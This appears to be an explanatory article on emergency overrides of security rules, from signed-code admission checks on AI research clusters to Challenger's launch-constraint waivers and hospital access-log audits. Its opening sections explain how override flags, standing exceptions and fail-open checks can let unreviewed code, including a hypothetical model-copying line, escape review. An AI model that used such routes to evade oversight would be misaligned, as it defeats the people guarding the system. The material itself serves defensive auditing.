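# Emergency overrides of signed-code and access rules: how they become routine and how they are audited

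## What an emergency override is and how it becomes routine

An emergency override is a built-in way to set aside a security rule in an emergency. The user declares the emergency, and the system grants access without checking the claim and records the event for later review. This is usually called break-glass, after the pane smashed to reach a fire alarm. Hospitals build break-glass overrides into patient-record systems so that doctors can open the file of an unconscious patient they have never treated, and companies keep spare administrator accounts for when the normal login fails.

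A code-integrity rule allows code to run only if a second person has reviewed it, a trusted system has built it and it carries a valid signature. Software companies that enforce such a rule need a way to override it. AI developers have reason to want the rule on their research clusters, the large pools of machines where they train and test models, because a program running there may be able to copy the models. They also have reason to want an override, and the rule still protects the cluster as long as people seldom use the override.

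### The path of a research job

Suppose an engineer has changed the program that feeds data into a training run and wants to start the run with the new version. Google sets out the steps for its own services in a document last updated in May 2024. *Deploying Code*, by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, gives a more general version that would fit most clusters.

The engineer submits the change to a shared repository, where a colleague has to read and approve it. A build system then compiles the approved source into a program in a locked-down environment, so the engineer cannot substitute an unreviewed local copy. The build system also produces provenance, a signed record of the source code and build steps. The record includes a cryptographic hash of the program, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The signing key must be stored where the engineer's build commands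 cannot reach it, because a malicious build script could otherwise steal the key and sign anything.

The finished program goes into a container image, a sealed package with everything it needs to run, and the engineer asks the cluster to start a job from that image. Before starting any job, the cluster runs an automatic test called the admission check. According to Spradlin and colleagues, the check verifies the signature on the provenance, then compares the hash in the provenance with the image, and finally compares the provenance with the cluster's policy, which might require reviewed source from a particular repository. The check works only at a choke point, a place through which every request has to pass. In Kubernetes, a common cluster manager, that means setting up the worker machines to accept jobs only from the central controller.

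At Google, the controller withholds a job's credentials until the job's code passes a test, even when the engineer submitting it is authorized to submit jobs.

To override this last step, the engineer resends the request with an emergency marker and, usually, a sentence of explanation. The controller then starts the job without requiring it to pass the admission check. Because only that check enforced the requirements for a review, a trusted build and a signature, the job may lack all three. Google's system has an emergency flag of this kind.

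Google says that human review before every run does not suit the iterative development of machine-learning code, and it uses other controls there. It also lets development jobs run under fewer restrictions if they have no access to sensitive data. If a cluster required full review of every small experiment, its researchers would probably turn to the override within days, even without an emergency.

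### Why anyone builds one

The standard case is an outage. Spradlin and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to steer traffic away from a failing server when the normal review and build would take too long. The delay would leave users without service for longer. An urgent security fix presents the same problem.

The checking system can also break down, and the cluster must then either refuse all jobs (fail closed) or admit all of them (fail open). Spradlin and colleagues say that failing open is often necessary to keep a service available, especially when a company is first introducing the check. But if the check fails open, an attacker who can disable it can get around the rule. With an override, the cluster can fail closed and an engineer with an urgent need can still run a job, under their own name and with a record.

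The same paper requires every break-glass deployment to raise an alarm and get a quick audit, because an attacker can use the override too. These deployments also have to be rare enough for the auditors to tell an attack from ordinary use, so frequent use makes attacks harder to detect even when every use is innocent.

### Overrides, exceptions, bypasses and loose permissions

Unreviewed code can reach the cluster in other ways, and a company that lumps them all together will misread its own logs.

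A standing exception is a lasting exemption that someone with authority grants in advance. Google lets a service with a valid, approved exception run under a looser policy, which in rare cases turns the check off entirely. When such a service starts a job, nobody declares an emergency and no alarm goes off, because the job complies with its policy. The exception may have been sound when someone approved it, but the risk is that nobody reviews it again.

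An undetected bypass of the choke point leaves no usable record. For example, an engineer might log in to a worker machine directly and start the program by hand, or an intruder might sign a program with a stolen key. In the second case, the log will show an apparently valid job.

A permission can also be too broad. Suppose the policy accepts any image from any repository in the company, including personal ones. The engineer's unreviewed job then passes the admission check without an override, so reviewing the override logs won't reveal this fault in the policy.

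In practice, these categories can substitute for one another. A company can quickly eliminate its overrides by giving a standing exception to every team that asks, or by loosening the policy until nothing fails. Anyone who reports a fall in overrides should therefore also report how the list of exceptions changed.

### Three kinds of misuse, and an engineer at 2 a.m.

Override mechanisms exist for real emergencies. Other uses can be grouped by motive. Malicious use comes from an insider with bad intent or an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. Use for convenience comes from someone who could have followed the rule without undue difficulty but did not want to. Honest use serves a legitimate need that the rule should have covered, when no reasonable ordinary route existed. "Misuse" is a harsh word for this last kind, but it belongs on the list because the override takes the place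 of a procedure that nobody has written.

Spradlin and colleagues distinguish only between well-meaning engineers and malicious adversaries, which is enough for designing defences but too coarse to explain a high override rate. Detection and quick revocation of access address malicious overrides. Overrides made for convenience call for added friction or a conversation with a manager. If engineers use overrides because the rule has a gap, disciplining them will only teach others to write better excuses, so someone has to change the rule.

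Suppose the engineer from the earlier example is working at 2 a.m. The training run has crashed because of a bug in the code that saves its progress, and a paper or product deadline is at nine. The fix is a single line, but nobody else is awake to review it. The engineer declares an emergency, the job starts, and the run finishes on time.

This is a break-glass override by the definitions above, because the engineer used the built-in route on their own declaration and left a record. Whether the use was proper is harder to judge. No service was down and nobody was in danger, but an idle cluster can waste a lot of money by morning. If a reviewer was on call and the engineer did not want to wait half an hour, the override was for convenience. If the company runs training jobs through the night, knows that they crash, and has arranged no night-time review, the override looks much more like the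 result of a gap in the rule, and another engineer will log the same one next week. The deadline alone does little to justify the override, because companies know about their deadlines months ahead and can plan for them.

In a worse case, the one-line fix comes with a second line that copies the model to an outside address. The hour, the flag and the typed explanation could all be the same as in the other cases. A reviewer who reads only the explanation could not tell the difference, so the record has to include the code that actually ran.

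And in the innocent versions, nothing bad happened. That is the part that makes the next override easier.

### Counting overrides

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by all requests of the same kind in the same period. Suppose a cluster logs 40 overrides among 2,000 jobs in March and 60 among 12,000 in September. The count rises by half, but the rate falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. A manager who sees only the counts may conclude that discipline is slipping.

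The rate depends on which jobs count as "of the same kind." If automated experiments account for most of the September jobs and never need an override, including them makes the rate misleadingly low. If all 60 overrides came from 300 jobs that people started by hand at night, the rate among those jobs is 20 percent, and something is plainly wrong with how the company handles night work. The same arithmetic applies in hospitals, with opened patient records in place of jobs. The raw count is still useful for working out how many overrides a company's reviewers will have to read.

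A missing denominator can hide a risk, as it did the night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, discussed whether cold would harm the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. They looked only at the temperatures of past flights on which the seals had suffered heat damage, and saw no pattern. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, included the undamaged flights and found that seals had suffered damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below.

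### Six waivers before Challenger

The same investigation found that people had repeatedly set a rule aside. In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an earlier mission, 51-B, and found that the first of its two O-rings had never sealed. Hot gas had eroded that ring by 0.171 inch, more than the predicted maximum of 0.090 inch, and had begun to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint in response. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a constraint stayed in place until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight.

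Mulloy then waived it for every flight that followed. Documents the Presidential Commission reviewed at its hearing of 2 May 1986 list six: 51-F, 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C. The waiver rate was 100 percent, which might go unnoticed if someone looked only at the count of six in about half a year.

During the readiness review for Challenger's last flight, three senior officials were unaware of the constraint, the reason for it and the "six consecutive waivers", according to the Presidential Commission. They were Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at NASA headquarters; Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program; and James Thomas, a deputy director of launch operations at Kennedy Space Center. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the seal problem and that the review record would show it, but the Commission found no mention of the constraint or of any waiver in the briefing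 documents for the flight readiness reviews. NASA required constraints to go up to Aldrich's level.

Retellings tend to omit two qualifications. First, headquarters did know about the erosion. Marshall and Thiokol managers briefed officials there on the earlier damage in August 1985 and advised that it was safe to keep flying, but headquarters did not learn of the constraint or its waivers. Second, the constraint covered the nozzle joint, whereas the seal that failed on Challenger was in a field joint, one of the joints between booster segments. Marshall's problem report on the field joints showed no constraint. The waivers therefore did not directly let the fatal fault through, but they are evidence of how the organisation treated its own warnings.

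They were more like a standing exception that the manager who had imposed the rule renewed one flight at a time. They were not break-glass overrides in the strict sense, because nobody was acting in a sudden emergency.

Each renewal had a supporting argument. For 51-F, the file recorded that test seals had survived 0.125 inch of erosion and that a mathematical model put the worst case for the second ring at 0.075 inch. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that a higher-pressure leak check also made a repeat unlikely. But the question in the 1980 letter was whether the problem would happen again, and much of this argument was about whether the seal would survive if it did. The problem, or something like it, did happen again, as five of the six flights came back with erosion or heat marks at a nozzle joint. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the panel, asked why a seal that had barely held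 should give any confidence that the next one would not do a little worse. He also pointed out that the erosion model was off by a factor of two for some of the data it was based on.

### Gradual acceptance or pressure of schedule

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster expecting to write about misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Winter 2025–26), she recalls that the official report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers", but that the transcripts in the National Archives changed her mind. She concluded that the investigators had misread how NASA's managers made decisions because they had not understood the language the managers used. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she says the apparent violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules".

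Vaughan calls what happened instead "the normalization of deviance", the process by which repeated departures from a rule, each without visible harm, come to be accepted as normal. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes it as a cycle. A sign of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. The next sign is then compared with what was accepted last time rather than with the original design standard, which allowed no erosion of the seals. By 1985 the argument was about how many thousandths of an inch of erosion were tolerable, although nobody had ever decided to abandon the original standard. Comparing Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, Vaughan calls both a "gradual slide into disaster".

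The other interpretation emphasizes schedule pressure. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, and the Presidential Commission found that even the nine missions of 1985 had strained the system. It wrote that the need to launch on time may occasionally have "obscured engineering concerns". The readiness review for Challenger's last flight took place while the previous mission was still in orbit, so nobody could consider the O-ring damage that inspectors found on that mission's boosters a few days later. Investigators looked for outside pressure to launch, found none, and traced the pressure to NASA's own schedule.

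The two readings overlap more than their supporters sometimes allow, since Vaughan's account also includes production pressure. They disagree about whether people knew they were cutting corners. Mulloy's written rationales favour Vaughan's reading, because a manager knowingly dodging a rule has little reason to commission tests and extend a model. But the failure to report the constraint upwards violated a written requirement, so it is hard to call it "consistent with NASA rules".

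In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system while Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a fix. When the Presidential Commission asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall had wanted old items off the list. The system then showed the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error. He said this was why the constraint did not come up in the review for Challenger. This looks more like people tiring of a recurring agenda item than a slow shift in engineering judgement.

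The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the schedule was the main cause, more time and staff would have reduced the number of waivers. If Vaughan is right, waivers might well have continued at a slower pace, each with a careful rationale, until someone who had not written the earlier ones compared the latest with the original standard. The six waivers fit Vaughan's explanation better, but a manager responsible for launching nine flights a year was unlikely to seek out such a reviewer.

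## Patient records opened by exception in a Norwegian hospital

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital whose electronic record system let staff open a patient's record by exception when the ordinary rule didn't allow it. They found the uses "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". They also judged that searching the log for misuse was unrealistic, because the log was huge and many entries gave a stock reason or one that explained nothing. By contrast, NASA's managers waived one launch constraint only six times, few enough for a commission to read the argument behind each waiver.

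Norwegian record systems typically offer two ways round the ordinary access rules, which Hystad (2014) describes in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access control in Norwegian hospitals. The general exception, *aktualisering*, covers lawful needs that are normal from the user's point of view but unforeseen in the access rules. Emergency access is for real emergencies only. It usually requires the user to give a reason and re-enter their password, and it may open only one part of the record at a time.

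Only emergency access is a break-glass override in the strict sense, although the general exception works in much the same way.

Hystad takes his figures for general exceptions and emergency access from Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009). In one month, staff at eight hospitals in Central Norway used the general exception 54,096 times and emergency access 67 times, a ratio of about 800 to 1.

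Hystad reports that the general exception accounted for 17 percent of all record openings and emergency access for 0.07 percent, but these percentages imply different totals. If 54,096 is 17 percent, the total is about 318,000, but if 67 is 0.07 percent, it is about 96,000. Elsewhere he calls the 17 percent a share of records rather than of openings. One total may count every opening and the other patient records, each of which staff may open many times. If the 54,096 were also a count of records, staff would have opened more than half of that month's records by exception at least once. This explanation is a guess from the arithmetic, but both 17 percent and more than half are far too high for something meant to be exceptional.

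### Why a role could not predict who needed the record

Most patient record systems use role-based access control. An administrator gives an employee a role, such as nurse on the lung ward, and the role determines the employee's permissions. When the nurse asks for a record, the system checks whether the role covers the ward where the patient is registered. This works well as long as neither the patient nor the employee changes wards.

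In 2014 Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, published an audit of four large hospital trusts, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*. Three of the four told the auditors that staff had to use the general exception to read a record before the patient arrived. For example, a surgeon preparing for a heart operation the following week would need the exception, because the surgeon's role gives no access until the patient is on the ward.

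After admission, doctors may revise a diagnosis several times before they get it right, and each revision can send the patient to another department for tests or treatment. When another ward calls in a specialist for an opinion, the specialist's role is still tied to their own ward. A doctor on night duty has the same problem several times a shift, because they cover wards that their daytime role does not include.

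Work on the record continues after the patient goes home. A late test result comes in, the family doctor phones with a question, or an insurance company asks for documents. The registration can also be wrong, so that the ward's own nurses can't open the record of a patient who is on the ward.

Almost all of this access is routine, and the hospital could have predicted much of it from its own appointment lists. But the access rule is based only on roles and wards, so employees are blocked and have to pick a reason from a list to open the record. This adds another exception to the log each time someone does the same job.

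Hystad reports that an internal project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, found that the general exception accounted for about 15 percent of all documents opened. A third of the most frequent users did not consciously choose a reason. Of 17 heavy users interviewed, about half called the procedure irritating and the other half said that you get used to it. The second group was describing what Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance, even though these employees were using a route that the hospital had given them.

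### Using the log to correct the rule

Even if the log was useless for catching misuse, it could help reduce exceptions. Rostad and Edsberg treated the informative reasons as a list of needs that the access rule had missed, and as starting points for meeting those needs without an exception. They thought log analysis could become very useful for this if hospitals logged events in a more structured and detailed form.

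In practice, someone would group the logged exceptions by task and check whether the hospital could have predicted each group of requests from information it already holds. For a surgeon preparing an operation, that information is the operating list. The hospital can then write a rule that opens the patient's record to the surgeon named on the list, and those exceptions should disappear from the log. No such information exists for a patient who collapses in the car park, so that exception has to stay.

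Rostad also recommended six new reasons for the menu that staff choose from:

- referrals from physicians
- handing information to another hospital or other health personnel on request
- requests from patients or their next of kin
- releasing information to insurers, lawyers or complaints bodies
- outpatient visits
- patients whom the administrative system had registered wrongly

A better menu is a weaker remedy than a new rule because it makes the log easier to read, but the employee still has to declare an exception every time. Rostad went further in the thesis and argued that access should follow the process of care, using information hospitals already have about that process.

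The 2014 audit describes several rules of this stronger kind. The University Hospital of North Norway gave on-call doctors an extra role that covered other departments, which provides access during night shifts. The Helse Bergen trust said it opened records to staff seven days before an appointment, but its psychiatric staff told the auditors they still had to use the exception. All four trusts kept records open after discharge, from 14 days in Oslo to 60 days in Bergen.

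Each of these rules reduces the number of exceptions by letting more people read more records without giving a reason. A 60-day window helps a secretary finish a letter, but it also keeps the record open to colleagues who have no such work to do. Here too, anyone who reports a fall in exceptions also needs to report what additional access the hospital allowed to achieve it.

### Access by care decision

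Norwegian regulators worried mainly about access that was too broad. In May 2006 the health supervision board and the data protection authority jointly inspected Haukeland University Hospital in Bergen, according to Helsetilsynet's *Elektronisk pasientjournal og taushetsplikt*. Hystad summarises the causes the board later identified, one of which was that hospitals granted wide access so that staff would not need the exceptions.

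Norway's answer was decision-based access, which had been in the national standard for patient records since 2001. Under this model, a decision about a patient's care gives staff access to the record, and belonging to the right department is no longer enough. The decision must concern "the completed or planned implementation of measures for the medical treatment of the patient", according to the requirement quoted in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021).

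In the standard's example, a surgeon operates on a patient and records a decision to call him back in a year, noting what information the follow-up will need. A year later a different doctor sees the patient, opens the record and selects the follow-up as the task. The system grants access because the surgeon's decision is on record, and logs the visit under that decision. The second doctor does not have to declare an exception, even though they may never have met the patient.

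DIPS, the largest supplier of hospital records in Norway, built this into its system with two kinds of template. Implicit templates open the record automatically when, for example, the patient is on the ward, has an appointment or is on the operating list. If none applies, the employee picks an explicit template, which is the general exception renamed. DIPS calls this "green light" access, and emergency access "blue light".

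By 2014 all the trusts in Western Norway used decision-based access, and those in the north and south-east planned to have it by 2016. Sørlandet Hospital, a trust in the south, had switched in October 2012. Hystad obtained the hospital's exception logs for August and September 2013, almost a year after the switch.

| Reason staff selected at Sørlandet, August–September 2013 | Openings | Share |
|---|---|---|
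| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 29.9% |
| Enquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20.1% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14.4% |
| Documents for public bodies, courts or insurers | 4,375 | 13.0% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9.2% |
| Patient notified to the hospital | 1,410 | 4.2% |
| External test result or note to assess | 1,315 | 3.9% |
| Consultation on another ward | 591 | 1.8% |
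| Enquiry from next of kin | 512 | 1.5% |
| Research, patient's own access, IT work | 495 | 1.5% |
| Emergency ("blue light") | 180 | 0.5% |
| Total | 33,577 | 100% |

Sørlandet had about 6,600 users, so this comes to roughly five exceptions per user in two months. The counts show that exceptions remained an everyday event, but they do not give an override rate without a total for all records opened. They also cannot show whether decision-based access helped without figures from before the switch.

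By then, the DIPS menu included equivalents of the first four reasons on Rostad's list. Enquiries from clinicians, patients and relatives, together with documents for outside bodies, made up 44 percent of the Sørlandet total. Staff still had to go through the menu 14,711 times for these tasks.

Most of the heaviest users of exceptions were not doctors. Secretaries averaged 19.9 exceptions each and consultants, an administrative grade in Norway, averaged 43, while senior doctors averaged 7.6. Secretaries and consultants together accounted for about half of all exceptions, and doctors for about 16 percent, based on each group's average multiplied by its size. The templates covered the treatment of patients better than the resulting paperwork.

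Hystad, who had helped to introduce decision-based access at several trusts, also questioned 18 users and 17 administrators over four rounds. In the last round, the users ranked the shortage of automatic templates as their biggest problem, followed by the lack of explicit templates that matched their real reason for opening a record. They said they had to declare access too often, for instance to check a test result. Some also felt that declaring it made them look as if they were doing something illegal.

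The administrators were more concerned with their own tools. They complained about a confusing interface and about having to enter by hand data that was already in the personnel system. They also wanted better support for analysing logs, but they ranked active use of the logs last among eight possible improvements. Agreement within both groups was very weak, so the exact order means little. The low ranking is still a bad sign for the approach that Rostad and Edsberg recommended, because the administrators would have to carry it out.

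A workaround can keep an access gap out of the exception log without fixing it, as one complaint shows. When a psychiatric department referred a patient to a medical ward, the ward's staff could open the referral but not the psychiatric note attached to it. Employees worked around this by manually sending the note to the ward's task list, which triggered an automatic template for documents in a workflow. The ward could then read the note without anyone declaring an exception.

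According to Sørlandet's closing report on the project, which Hystad cites, the hospital granted wider access than it first intended, partly because the software could not follow the care process for every user and partly because users found the exceptions cumbersome. The 33,577 exceptions occurred even with this wider access, and a stricter rule would presumably have produced more.

The national auditors found similar problems at the four larger trusts. Staff told them that the preset reasons did not fit their work, and the systems accepted any word or single character as a justification. At the University Hospital of North Norway, when one employee opened a record by exception, other staff could also read it through ordinary access for 24 hours without entering a reason themselves.

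### Frequent use and snooping

The 54,096 exceptions in a month do not by themselves show that hospital staff are snooping on a large scale, though some staff do snoop. In a 2008 survey that Hystad cites, 17.6 percent of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers admitted to having read a patient's record at least once without a professional reason. That figure is a share of people who have ever done this, and is unrelated to the 17 percent of openings that went through the general exception in a single month.

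The Sørlandet figures are much more consistent with an access rule that suits the work badly than with widespread snooping. Exceptions are concentrated in the handling of letters, enquiries and test results, and among the staff who do that work. Snooping as the main cause would not obviously explain why secretaries use the exception more than twice as often as senior doctors.

The recorded reasons do not prove innocence, because they come from the people whose conduct is in question. Users told Hystad that they could select the wrong template. The largest category at Sørlandet, internal control or quality assurance, may reflect real checks of records, or staff may have chosen it as a respectable label that fits almost anything. The log shows how often staff used the exception and which reasons they selected. To learn why they used it, someone has to compare the entries with other evidence,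 such as appointments and referrals, or ask the employee.

At these volumes, hardly anyone reviews the entries. At two minutes per entry, reviewing the 54,096 general exceptions would take about 1,800 hours, or a month of full-time work for roughly twelve people. The 67 emergency entries would take a little over two hours. Yeng and colleagues note that the Norwegian rules require hospitals to check self-authorised access for abuse. Of the trusts in the audit, only Helse Bergen reported a fixed monthly review, and it covered emergency access alone. A high rate of exceptions is therefore a poor measure of how much abuse there is, but it does make abuse harder to detect.

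A low rate can also mislead, because someone with broad ordinary access can snoop without declaring anything. In a survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, also cited by Hystad, 51.9 percent agreed at least partly that they could read confidential information about patients they were not responsible for.

Fear of the log can also deter staff from legitimate use of the exception. In the same Oslo survey, 14.7 percent of respondents agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they should have read for professional reasons.

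## Checking hospital access logs after the fact

In early 2018, 197 employees of HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, opened the file of one well-known patient. The hospital concluded that 100 of them had no lawful reason to look, and later corrected the number to 85. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, published its investigation in March 2019 as *Toegang tot digitale patiëntdossiers door medewerkers van het HagaZiekenhuis*. Three months later it fined the hospital in *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), partly because Haga almost never checked its log, which recorded every time a file was opened.

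The Norwegian hospitals had more exceptions than anyone could review. Haga's policy was to check only six randomly chosen files a year, and by the end of October 2018 the hospital had not yet checked any of them.

### The emergency button

At Haga, an employee's access depended on their specialty or ward. The hospital closed psychiatry, psychology, medical social work and sexology records to everyone outside those specialties. Its break-glass override was an emergency button.

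A warning screen appeared when an employee searched for a patient who was not on their department's clinic schedule, worklist or bed list, or when they opened the file of a specialty for which they had no rights. The screen displayed a message that they were not authorised and a prompt for the reason they needed access anyway. Anyone who gave a reason could continue.

The authority objected to the login, because employees could get in with only a username and password, and to how the hospital checked the log. It had no objection to the access policy or to the logging itself. Haga replied that neither failing had caused the breach. This argument was reasonable for the login, since a second factor keeps out someone with a stolen password, and the hospital's problem was its own curious staff. The authority answered that both measures help to prevent and detect unauthorised access, and that a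 hospital needs the full set of measures.

The authority did not report how many of the 85 employees went through the emergency screen. Some may never have seen it, because Haga had set many permissions too broadly, a problem it discovered in April 2018. A review limited to emergency access would have missed any such employees.

### Six files a year

Haga's policy required a check of one randomly chosen file every two months. If the file belonged to a celebrity, an employee or a patient in a sensitive specialty such as psychiatry, the checker had to review its entire log. The policy also required regular checks of emergency access but set no schedule for them.

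Between January and October 2018 the hospital checked the access logs for seven patient files. One was the well-known patient's, which stood out because so many people had opened it. Patients or employees had asked for the other six checks, which found nothing. Haga said the aftermath of the breach had left no time for the random checks, and it began the first one in January 2019. Nobody separately checked the use of the emergency button.

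The work was slow because somebody had to check by hand, line by line, whether each person in the log belonged to the patient's treatment team. Haga estimated that the first three of five steps took about eight hours, a third to a half of the whole job, so one file took 16 to 24 hours. The hospital had about 28,500 admissions in 2017, and checking the files for 1% of them at that pace would have required three or four full-time employees.

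Haga asked which rule made checking six files insufficient. The Dutch standard for information security in healthcare, NEN 7510, requires only that hospitals review their logs regularly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, cited its published 2013 position that review must be systematic and consistent, and that random samples and complaints are not enough. It argued that randomly selecting a few files does not target misuse or risk. Haga did not search its logs for outliers or have automatic alerts for unusual numbers of file openings.

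The authority also compared the six files with the size of the hospital, which had 158,000 first outpatient visits and 52,000 emergency consultations in a year, besides its admissions. It rejected the hospital's argument that it lacked time, because a shortage of resources does not excuse a violation.

During the proceedings, Haga offered to manually review every file opened through the emergency button each week. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepted this without reservation. It did not accept reviewing only six files a year for all other access, because employees can also misuse their ordinary permissions. It reasoned that if Haga could manually review all emergency openings, Haga could also review more than six other files.

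The hospital was not told how many files to check. It did not have to check every file, but it had to explain how its method, such as a profile of warning signs, would detect enough of the unlawful openings. This requirement is harder to meet than a quota, and probably better, because a hospital can meet a quota with checks that find nothing.

The order gave Haga fifteen weeks, until 1 October 2019, to require two-factor login and to check its logs regularly. Haga would owe €100,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €300,000.

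### The fine in court

The authority fined Haga €460,000, made up of a standard amount of €310,000, plus €75,000 for the seriousness and length of the violation and another €75,000 for negligence. In a public reply printed by the Dutch technology site Computable, Haga pointed out that it registered everyone who opened a file, so it could always check any employee's activity. The authority had said much the same, but the violation was that Haga so rarely checked.

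The District Court of The Hague cut the fine to €350,000 by reducing the increases on the standard amount from €150,000 to €40,000. According to Legal 500's *GDPR decisions* (2021), the court found the standard amount reasonable but the increases too high, because the hospital had taken steps against unauthorised access. The hospital had also introduced two-factor login and intensified its controls while its objection was pending. The privacy professionals' association IAPP quotes the court as saying that the original fine "leads to a disproportionate sanction".

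The authority also fined the Amsterdam hospital OLVG €440,000 for failings similar to Haga's, in a second decision with the same title, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2020). OLVG also logged every opening of a record automatically but, as Computable reported, checked the log too seldom. It introduced a fixed procedure for log review during the investigation and did not contest the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records*. Regulators can evidently get hospitals to start checking, but showing whether fewer employees then snooped would require a count of improper openings before and after.

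### Choosing which accesses to examine

Random samples are a poor way to catch snoopers, as the authority said, but a large enough one can give an unbiased estimate of how common improper access is, a use the authority did not mention. The other usual methods cannot do this because they are aimed where someone already expects trouble. Haga's sample of six files was far too small for such an estimate, so it was not useful for either purpose.

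Checking who opened the files of famous patients and colleagues takes little work and is effective for the cases it covers. Of the employees who opened the well-known patient's file, 43 percent had no lawful reason, a far higher share than a random sample would find. But the check misses a nurse who looks up a former partner or a neighbour, because those patients are not on any list, and the authority itself names relatives and acquaintances as typical targets. A hospital can catch some of these cases by comparing surnames and home addresses, but this also flags many innocent coincidences.

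Complaints can reveal such cases because the patient may know who had a motive to look. But a patient has to suspect something first, and most people never learn who has opened their file. The six requested checks at Haga suggest that complaints may yield little, although six is too few to judge the method by.

The remaining approaches use a computer to go through the whole log. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), by Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre, relies on the fact that the reason for an access is usually recorded elsewhere in the hospital's database. If Dr Dave opens Alice's record, the program looks for an appointment linking the two. If it finds one, it marks the access as explained, and nobody has to look at it. The paper calls such a link an explanation template. Its algorithms discover common templates from the data, so administrators do not have to write them all. They also infer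 which employees work together, which helps explain why a nurse on Dave's team opened the record too.

The Norwegian DIPS system used the same kind of information to grant access to records in advance. Fabbri and LeFevre used it to explain accesses after they had been logged, and could explain over 94 percent of those in access logs from the University of Michigan Health System.

That figure measures coverage, not accuracy. An explained access can still be improper, for instance when a colleague on the right ward reads far more than the work requires, and a proper access can go unexplained because nobody recorded the phone call that prompted it. At 6 percent, a million accesses would still include 60,000 unexplained ones.

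Statistical detection learns from past judgements instead. In *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access to electronic health records* (2011), Aziz Boxwala and colleagues used two months of access logs and other organisational data to derive 26 features that might distinguish suspicious accesses. Privacy officers labelled selected events as suspicious or appropriate, and the researchers trained a logistic regression and a support vector machine on 1,291 of them.

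The first test measured how well each model ranked suspicious events above appropriate ones. A score of 1 means that every suspicious event ranks above every appropriate one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The logistic regression scored 0.91 and the support vector machine 0.95. The harder test used 58 accesses that the institution had separately investigated and found improper. The logistic regression caught 76 percent of them, the support vector machine caught 79 percent, and the simpler baseline method caught none.

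The better model still missed about 12 of the 58 known cases. Neither test shows how many alarms it would raise on a full log, which is mostly what a privacy officer thinking of using it would want to know. All 58 known cases were improper, so that test could not produce a false alarm, and the 1,291 labelled events were not a representative sample of the log.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a hospital logs 1,000,000 accesses, of which 1,000, or 0.1 percent, are improper. Suppose also that its detector catches 95 percent of improper accesses and wrongly flags 1 percent of proper ones, which is better than Boxwala and colleagues' models did on the 58 known cases. The detector catches 950 improper accesses, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 proper ones. Of the 10,940 alarms that reviewers receive, only about 9 percent are real.

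At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 1,800 hours, or a year of full-time work for one person. More than nine times out of ten, the reviewer will be asking a colleague to explain access that was proper. Reviewers may start to dismiss alarms without checking them, including the 950 real ones.

The detector is worth having because about 950 of its 10,940 alarms (8.7 percent) are real, while a reviewer who picked the same number of accesses at random would expect to find only 11 improper ones. To make the alarms easier to believe, the hospital would do best to reduce false alarms, since even catching every improper access would raise the share of real alarms to only 9.1 percent.

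Another way to reduce false alarms is to remove the explained accesses first. If templates cleared 94 percent of the log, as they did at Michigan, without clearing any improper accesses, the same detector would check only 60,000 accesses and most of its alarms would be real. But if half of the improper accesses had an innocent-looking explanation, the hospital would never examine those 500.

| Method, applied to 1,000,000 accesses with 1,000 improper | Alarms | Real alarms | Share real |
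|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 1% false alarms | 10,940 | 950 | 9% |
| Detector with 0.1% false alarms | 1,949 | 950 | 49% |
| Explained accesses removed, then the 1% detector | 1,540 | 950 | 62% |
| The same, if half the improper accesses are explained | 1,070 | 475 | 44% |

The last two rows assume that the detector has the same error rates on unexplained accesses as on the whole log. It would probably do worse on unexplained accesses, because the ones that templates cannot explain are also the ones that look odd.

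The underlying rate of misuse matters as much as the detector's accuracy. On the well-known patient's file at Haga, counting each of the 197 employees once, the same detector would flag about 81 of the 85 snoopers and one innocent colleague. Checking only the files of famous patients can therefore work better than running a sophisticated model on the whole log. For the same reason, it makes sense to review overrides separately from ordinary use, provided they stay few and the improper uses are concentrated among them. The Norwegian exceptions were too numerous and too routine for this approach to work.

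### Audit instead of prior permission

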